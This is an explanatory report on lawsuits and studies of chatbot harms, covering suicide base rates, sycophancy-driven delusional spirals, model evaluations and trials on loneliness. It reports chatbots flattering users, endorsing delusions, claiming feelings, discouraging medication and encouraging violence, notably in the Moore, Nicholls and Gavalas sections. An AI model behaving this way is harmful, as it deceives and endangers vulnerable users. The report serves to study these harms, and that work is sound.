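State governments can sue without bringing a claim over a particular death. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated and share lawyers, so long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. As examples of harm, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence,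 gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Intent may be hard to prove, because sycophancy can arise without it. But a state that accuses a company of misleading the public generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on policy for the whole industry.

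Florida had filed a similar case in June. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

| Case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Setzer | Judge let most claims proceed; parties then agreed to settle |
| Peralta | Parties agreed to settle |
| Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases | No known ruling on whether the claims are valid |
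| Habib | Allegations only |
| Emma | Allegations only; the case has moved to federal court |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Allegations only |
| Florida against OpenAI | Allegations only; a judge has decided which court will hear it |

### How many deaths to expect by chance

Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide even if it has no effect on them. The expected number is easy to calculate:

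expected deaths = number of users × yearly suicide rate × years

The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. For a companion app with 20 million users, the same rate would mean about 1,800 suicides a year, or fewer if many users were young teenagers, who have a lower rate. These figures are rough because users differ from the world population in age, country and health.

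Many of these people would also have used ChatGPT shortly before they died. If the average weekly user opened it on two days a week, about 400 of the weekly deaths would fall, by chance alone, on a day when the person had used it.

Some people who die by suicide would have discussed it with ChatGPT even if the chatbot played no part in their deaths. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal intent each week. If one in a thousand of them died by suicide within a year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, there would be about 1,200 deaths in which the family might find a conversation about suicide on the phone. That rate is only an illustration, but it shows that such a conversation is not, by itself, evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

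By the same arithmetic, a serious effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but total suicides worldwide would rise by only about 0.1%, far too little to stand out. A 1% fall would save as many people and be as hard to detect, and no family would know that the chatbot had helped. The number of lawsuits doesn't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate, because some families who sue may be wrong about the cause, and others never read the chat logs that might lead them to sue.

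### What chat logs, timing and comparisons can add

Chat logs are most useful as evidence when they show more than a mention of suicide, such as who raised the subject, whether the chatbot supplied dangerous information the user didn't already have, and whether the user changed a plan after a reply. If a user was about to tell a parent about suicidal thoughts and the chatbot talked him out of it, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death than its failure to give a helpline number. Even a complete log can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

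The order of events also gives some evidence about cause. Sewell became withdrawn after he started using Character.AI, which fits his mother's account. But a boy in the early stages of depression might also withdraw and look for comfort in an app, and losing his phone five days before he died may have added to his distress. OpenAI says Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. The lawyers for Mathias and Emma say neither had an earlier illness. That strengthens their argument, but teenagers often hide distress, so a family may not know when it began.

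Timing and chat logs can still be enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not to be true. A jury could reasonably decide that a chatbot contributed to one death even if nobody knows whether chatbots raise the overall suicide rate.

To find out whether chatbots increase deaths overall, researchers would compare users with similar people who don't use them. A claim about defective design often requires comparing the chatbot involved with a safer version the company could have built. A chatbot might prevent more suicides than it causes and still have a defect that led to a particular death.

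Because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, researchers would need to match users and non-users on earlier suicidal thoughts, diagnoses and family circumstances. If the usual suicide rate is 9 per 100,000, a study would also have to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase.

Suicide attempts and calls to helplines are more common than deaths, so studies of attempts or calls could use fewer participants. Researchers could also compare outcomes before and after a company changes its model, or between users who receive an update at different times. Courts can order companies to hand over usage records, but a settlement can end a case before those records become public.

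## How long conversations can reinforce delusional beliefs

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it, for example that a neighbour is sending them messages through the television. Friends and relatives usually express doubt, but a chatbot that tends to agree with users may not. Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google allege that their chatbots strengthened users' delusions over weeks or months.

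### The feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism by which long conversations can reinforce delusional beliefs. *Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went to lunch without him, and asks whether they want him gone. Training on human approval has made the model inclined to agree with users, so it replies that the exclusion sounds deliberate and suggests other signs to watch for. He takes this as a second opinion from a well-informed outsider, though much of it is his own suspicion in more fluent words. The next day he writes with more certainty and mentions a meeting nobody invited him to. The model bases its reply on the conversation so far, which is now a longer story about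 plotting colleagues, so the reply goes further.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one small model, GPT-4o-mini, play both user and chatbot in 300 short conversations about a missed lunch. Another copy of the model rated each message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the experiment shows only that two language models can reinforce each other's paranoia. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes other simulated conversations in which delusion-related language built up much less when the model adjusted its replies to how delusional the user currently sounded.

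Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative, but two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics there in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

### How much an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where the man goes wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true / chance of agreement if it is false)

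Suppose he starts out 10% sure that his colleagues are plotting, which is odds of 1 to 9. A frank friend might agree with him 80% of the time if the plot were real and 40% of the time if it weren't, so each agreement based on fresh evidence should double the odds. Five agreements would raise his confidence from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%, which is odds of 32 to 9.

A chatbot that always agrees would do so whether or not the plot was real, so the fraction is 1 and he should still be 10% sure however many times it agrees. His mistake is to give the chatbot's agreement as much weight as the friend's. If the chatbot agreed with 95% of true suspicions and 90% of false ones, five agreements would justify moving only from 10% to 13%.

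*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who makes this one mistake but otherwise reasons perfectly. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.

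The simulated user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. She did so in half of the 10,000 simulated conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly above that of the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up evidence at random misled her less often than a sycophantic one, because its errors did not depend on her opinions.

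Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helped, but the chatbot could still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning the user also helped. A warned user quickly spotted a chatbot that flattered her constantly, but was less likely to notice one that flattered her half the time or less. By Bayes' rule, a user who fully understands how such chatbots behave will become 99% sure of something false in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all levels of sycophancy.

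Real users do not reason this well. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept talking to them.

### What 19 users' conversations contain

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The team found them through a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, journalists who had investigated some of their stories, and the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

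Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted. The researchers compared its answers with their own on 560 messages, and the two matched 77.9% of the time. The model was less reliable on some codes. For example, the researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it had flagged as violent thoughts.

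About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussion of whether the AI was conscious. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% of their messages, they described the user or the user's ideas as hugely important, and one told a user that his idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". All 19 users treated the chatbot as a conscious being at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings.

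In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have been more likely both to fall in love and to keep talking.

The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, then looked at what the chatbot wrote next.

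| Chatbot's response in the study by Moore and colleagues | After suicidal statements (69) | After violent statements (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. Companies may have trained their models to discourage suicide more thoroughly than violence, which would explain part of the gap between how chatbots respond to the two. The percentages are based on few statements, and a handful of users may have made most of them.

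The study has no logs from people who came to no harm, so it can't show whether this much sycophancy is unusual. It also has no medical records. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such episodes. Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of their participants matched the logs, which makes the accounts more credible but doesn't add many new cases.

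### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of the logged replies came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them write their own replies to users' messages in 589 excerpts from 18 of the logs. An AI judge looked for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious. These appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's and 70% of those from a version of Grok 4.20.

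That comparison makes the newer models look better than they are, because the researchers had selected the excerpts for their bad replies. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. Against that fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 was still a large improvement, but Grok 4.20 was worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had retired.

Longer conversation histories made several model behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Newer, larger and "reasoning" models were not reliably safer.

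### When a long history helps

A long history can also make a model more careful. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models in December 2025 on a conversation that one researcher had held with GPT-5 while playing a depressed, withdrawn man called Lee. Over 116 turns, Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-5 took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

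The researchers gave each model none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, with Anima's replies presented as the model's own. They then sent new messages from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk (such as accepting or adding to the delusion) and for safety (such as questioning it and suggesting outside help).

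| Model tested by Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; already risky with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
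| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, then levelled off |

With no conversation history, GPT-4o denied being conscious, but after all 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". Grok seemed to mistake delusions for fiction. When Lee described an evil presence in his mirror, it told him to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards.

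Gemini often discouraged a dangerous act while accepting the belief behind it. After 50 turns it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers because, it said, they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues consider this kind of advice fragile, because Lee would lose his reason to take the medication if he decided that the simulation worked differently.

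The two safer models treated the same history as evidence that Lee was ill. Claude typically stopped the conversation, admitted that it had been reinforcing the delusion and urged him to contact someone he trusted. But in one reply it told him that the awakening was real while trying to stop him recruiting followers.

In these replies, praise for the user was not associated with risk. Some of the most harmful replies contained no compliments and treated the simulation as fact. A company that tests for sycophancy by looking for flattery could miss these replies.

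The improvement in GPT-5.2 seems to conflict with *DelusionEval*, in which its successor GPT-5.4 became more delusional as the history grew. The studies' different starting points may explain this. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, so the first 50 turns gave a model its first clear signs that the user was ill. Most *DelusionEval* excerpts already contained such signs, and extra messages may mainly have added examples of a chatbot going along with the delusions. Claude's safety score fits this explanation, since it peaked at 2.79 after 50 turns and fell to 2.47 after 116.

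Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented patient and, with few exceptions, collected one reply per model for each message and length of conversation history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study's small number of models and loosely scripted conversation. The loose script matters less, because every model received the same finished transcript. A bigger uncertainty is that the team reached the models through a service for developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use, which may behave differently.

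### Two cases in court

In early August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Later that month, Soelberg's estate filed a separate lawsuit that blames the chatbot's design for both deaths, as announced in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*.

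In the days before the killing, Soelberg posted videos in which he appeared to scroll through what ChatGPT had written about him, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*. The same report mentions earlier arrests, including one in February 2025 for driving under the influence. The arrests suggest he was already struggling, but they don't show when he became delusional. The full chat logs could show whether he suspected his mother before ChatGPT wrote anything about her.

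Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, started using Google's Gemini for writing and shopping. After Google introduced a voice version, he told it, "You're way too real", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026). He died by suicide on 2 October 2025, and his father sued Google the following March. The lawsuit describes a decline over two months, according to Bloomberg Law.

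The lawsuit alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he was rescuing his conscious "AI wife" and sent him, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot in Miami. O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the alleged mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and leave no witnesses. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to crisis hotlines, according to Particle.news' *Wrongful-Death Suit Says Google's Gemini Coached Suicide and Urged 'Mass-Casualty' Mission*. Both accounts could be accurate, because in the tests by Nicholls and colleagues, Gemini could give sensible advice and sustain a delusion in the same reply.

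### New illness, worse illness or only new content

A chatbot might bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or merely supply the subject of a delusion the person would have had anyway.

Delusions have long involved the technology of the day. In 1919 a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients feared radios, satellites and implanted chips. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, psychosis researcher Hamilton Morrin says that delusions about AI follow the same themes. But he thinks chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they answer the user, and their answers reinforce the belief.

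The evidence that chatbots can worsen an illness is stronger. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a case report on a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed with his fears about medication, told him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic. At first, his doctors thought the drug wasn't working. He improved after they switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and the chatbot, and helped him reconnect with people. Because these changes came together, it's unclear how much each one helped, but missed medication is a well-understood cause of relapse.

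Another team searched psychiatric records and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their symptoms or contributed to new ones, most often delusions. All of them were already receiving psychiatric care, so this kind of search can't show what happens to people with no history of illness.

Claims that chatbots can cause new psychosis rest on cases with several possible causes. A 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative, and GPT-4o told her, "you're not crazy". She had also gone about two nights without sleep and was taking stimulants, either of which can bring on psychosis. Torres had no history of mental illness, but he was using ketamine, which can cause similar symptoms, and took more of it on the chatbot's advice. Regardless of what it writes, a chatbot could also contribute to psychosis by keeping someone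 awake.

As with suicides, some cases will coincide with chatbot use by chance. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop one each year. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025. That is too few to show that chatbots raise the overall rate, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported. OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show which of them were ill before they used ChatGPT.

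Chatbots very probably worsen some existing illnesses. They may also trigger a first episode in vulnerable people. Such people often don't know beforehand that they are vulnerable, which makes it hard to distinguish causing an illness from bringing it out. There is much less evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in a rested, sober person with no vulnerability.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

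*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* traces the idea of AI psychosis to the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard, who warned in 2023 that chatbots could become central to people's delusions. The media have since popularised the term, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that it is not a recognised diagnosis.

Psychosis usually means more than delusions. It can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking, which Nicholls and colleagues note are absent from most reported cases. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which describes the symptom without assuming a cause. The comparison with *folie à deux* also fits imperfectly. In the classic form, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone else, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot has no illness to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues use the phrase only as a comparison and make no strong claim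 that chatbots hold beliefs.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* also points out that nobody knows what condition most people in the reported cases had. Some may have had mania, a reaction to drugs or the start of schizophrenia, which need different treatments. A doctor who diagnosed only "AI psychosis" might stop the patient from using the chatbot but leave the underlying illness undetected. Dohnány and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients how they use chatbots and whether this has changed their beliefs or relationships, which is useful whatever the diagnosis.

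## Loneliness, emotional dependence and relationships with other people

AI companions could affect both loneliness and isolation. Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have less company or closeness than they want. Isolation is a lack of contact with other people, so someone can be lonely in a busy office or content living alone.

A widower might talk to an AI companion on Sunday evenings and feel happier for an hour or two. If he does this instead of ringing his daughter, the companion has displaced some of his contact with her. If he gets used to a listener that never interrupts or gets bored, he may also enjoy their calls less, even if he still rings as often. Relief can appear within minutes, while displacement and changed expectations may take weeks or months. A one-day experiment could therefore find a benefit and a month-long one a harm, and both could be correct.

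### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People underestimated how much the companion would help. The other person was a stranger, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes, so the experiment doesn't show that a companion can match a friend.

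The team then compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could do only basic tasks. The relief depended partly on how well the chatbot handled the conversation, but more on whether people felt heard, meaning it seemed to understand them and take them seriously.

In another of the studies, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over seven days. A week is still short, and a drop in loneliness right after a chat may not last until the next morning. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist who has run a longer trial, said in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard".

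### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Li's own trial involved 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, compared with about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

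Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to be a supportive friend, and its messages showed more empathy than the students' did. People felt less negative after talking to it. But they expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly by caring for someone else. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a student can also invite you to a study group. A third of the people in the student pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

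The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam. It is also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start. Outside a trial, nobody assigns a lonely person a willing texting partner. The researchers say the result doesn't show that chatbots are harmful.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

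Some participants did feel that Replika had affected their social lives. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see it as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends. These results do not show whether the effect was good or bad, because the study measured only its size. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, a harmful 2 and a helpful 6 both counted as an effect of 2.

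A much larger French trial found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part. The AI group found the conversations pleasant, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

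This is the most direct evidence of displacement so far, because the study randomly assigned who talked to the AI. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the plan registered by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), listed real-life interactions as an outcome, so the researchers did not pick that measure after seeing the results.

A daily conversation can be short, so the time it takes may not explain why people spent less time with friends. Fréget suggests that talking to an AI may prolong brooding or reinforce a grievance, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. If so, writing about one's troubles every day might do the same, but the trial had no journal group to test this. The trial also asked people to confide daily whether or not they wanted to, so the effect may differ for people who choose to talk to a chatbot.

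The size of the trials probably explains part of the conflict with the Replika result. A rough formula gives the smallest difference a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the answer is in standard deviations.

| Trial | People per group (approximate) | Smallest detectable difference |
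|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 92 | 0.41 |
| UBC texting trial | 99 | 0.40 |
| Fréget and colleagues | 6,180 | 0.05 |

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start makes a trial more sensitive than this. Even so, the Replika trial could easily have missed an effect that the French trial would have found. By the same arithmetic, the French effects could be statistically clear but small for any one person.

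Two other trials gave every participant a chatbot, so they compare ways of using one. One, a four-week trial of 981 people run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what people talked about. Voice seemed at first to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. 404 Media reports that heavier users were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is only a correlation.

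The British trial by Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking the model was, from cold to warm. After four weeks, people with the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10) on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. This null result is more informative than the one for Replika because it rules out all but small effects. But it concerns only the effect of warmth, and both versions could displace contact with other people, such as phone calls.

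### When friends seem like harder work

A chatbot that flatters its users may also change how they see their friends and families. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 American adults. The researchers compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which affirmed whatever the user thought, with a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

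In the first study, people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI. A second group then discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic version gave them more understanding and validation than the neutral one, but its practical advice was no better.

The third study asked 592 people how they expected a conversation about the same problem to go with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26). That feeling could help explain how a brief chat displaces a longer one with a friend, since people who feel they have talked a problem through have less reason to call anyone.

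A three-week trial with 1,364 people followed, in which those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. At the end, the group with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the group with a neutral one. This gap of 0.20 standard deviations means the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed people's expectations of social interaction without displacing it.

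According to the researchers' analysis, the important factor was how the chatbot compared with the people in someone's life. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, although participants did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. An alternative explanation is that the chatbot turned users against their friends by taking the users' side in quarrels. The researchers tested this on another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after a single conversation.

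The drop in satisfaction needs confirmation, because the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. They also compared the flattering chatbot with a neutral one, so the result doesn't show that people who talk to a flattering chatbot end up less satisfied than people who talk to none. The team chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But the chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and a companion that remembers might have a stronger effect.

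People may choose a sycophantic chatbot anyway. When 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best.

A chatbot can also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go through with it than those who talked to the AI about something else. The AI's supportive tone did not make the real conversation seem worse by comparison. The purpose of the chat may matter, since rehearsing a conversation is unlikely to feel like a replacement for it.

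### How loneliness and use can each predict the other

Few trials last longer than a month, but a survey study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), questioned more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use of chatbots, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Social use includes asking for advice on life decisions, so it is much broader than having a companion.

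Two equations show how researchers can look for effects in both directions at once:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + other influences

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + other influences

The numbers a and c measure persistence. For example, people who are lonely in January tend to still be lonely in May. The number b measures whether, among people who are equally lonely in January, those who use chatbots more are lonelier in May. The number d measures whether, among people who use chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones use them more in May. Both b and d can be above zero. For example, a woman might turn to a chatbot because she is lonely, and then be lonelier four months later than she would otherwise have been.

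Folk and Dunn found this pattern when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Dunn expects a broad sense of connection to change more slowly than a feeling of isolation, so a year may have been too short to detect a change.

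Effects in both directions need not produce a downward spiral. As an invented example, suppose that a and c are 0.5 and b and d are 0.1, with everything measured in standard deviations, and that a bereavement raises someone's loneliness by one standard deviation.

| Months after the bereavement | Extra loneliness | Extra chatbot use | Extra loneliness if use had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
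| 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.260 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.125 |

The chatbot slows her recovery slightly but doesn't stop it. Loneliness and use would keep increasing each other only if b × d were greater than (1 − a) × (1 − c). In the example, b × d is 0.01 and (1 − a) × (1 − c) is 0.25. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and similar in size in both directions, and he cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral.

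He also pointed out that another change in people's lives might increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The surveys asked about breakups, moves and other major events, none of which predicted greater use, but they could not cover everything. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The French trial does not depend on ruling out other causes in this way, and its result makes it more plausible that chatbot use increases loneliness.

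Any wider decline in social contact began well before modern chatbots became available. The number of words people spoke in a day fell by an estimated 28% between 2005 and 2019, according to an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, also described by the Association for Psychological Science. Figures showing that people see less of each other are therefore poor evidence against AI companions.

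### Confiding in a companion

A Stanford study of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that users who disclosed more about themselves to chatbots tended to fare worse, whereas confiding in other people usually brings closeness. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), the study covered more than 1,000 users, and those with few friends who turned to the app for companionship had poor well-being. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article that appears to describe an earlier version of the work, gives a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and naming companionship as the main reason for using chatbots.

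In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, two of the researchers suggest that a chatbot cannot share anything about its own life in return and may respond badly to emotional subjects. One of them compares the result to a "social snack" that satisfies a craving for a while.

A simpler explanation is that people in trouble have more to confide. Trials can help test this by randomly assigning who talks about their feelings. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants assigned to discuss personal matters had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those assigned to discuss British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Personal topics also slightly increased loneliness in the 981-person trial. Confiding in a chatbot may do a little harm on average, but effects this small suggest that the strong correlation among Character.AI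 users arises mostly because people who are already struggling confide more.

### When reliance becomes dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot that the user struggles to control and that causes distress or crowds out other parts of life. For example, a user meets this definition if she keeps trying to stop at midnight, is still typing at 3 a.m. and is missing work. Talking to a companion every night or loving it is not enough by itself.

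Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, describing overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They looked for 14 related behaviours in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing conversations that consisted only of role-play. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm in 10.5%.

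The first figure sounds alarming, but it depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

| Behaviour in the study by Nguyen and colleagues | Instances |
|---|---|
| Shares personal information | 608 |
| Treats the AI as a real friend or partner | 457 |
| Trusts its judgement on personal matters | 201 |
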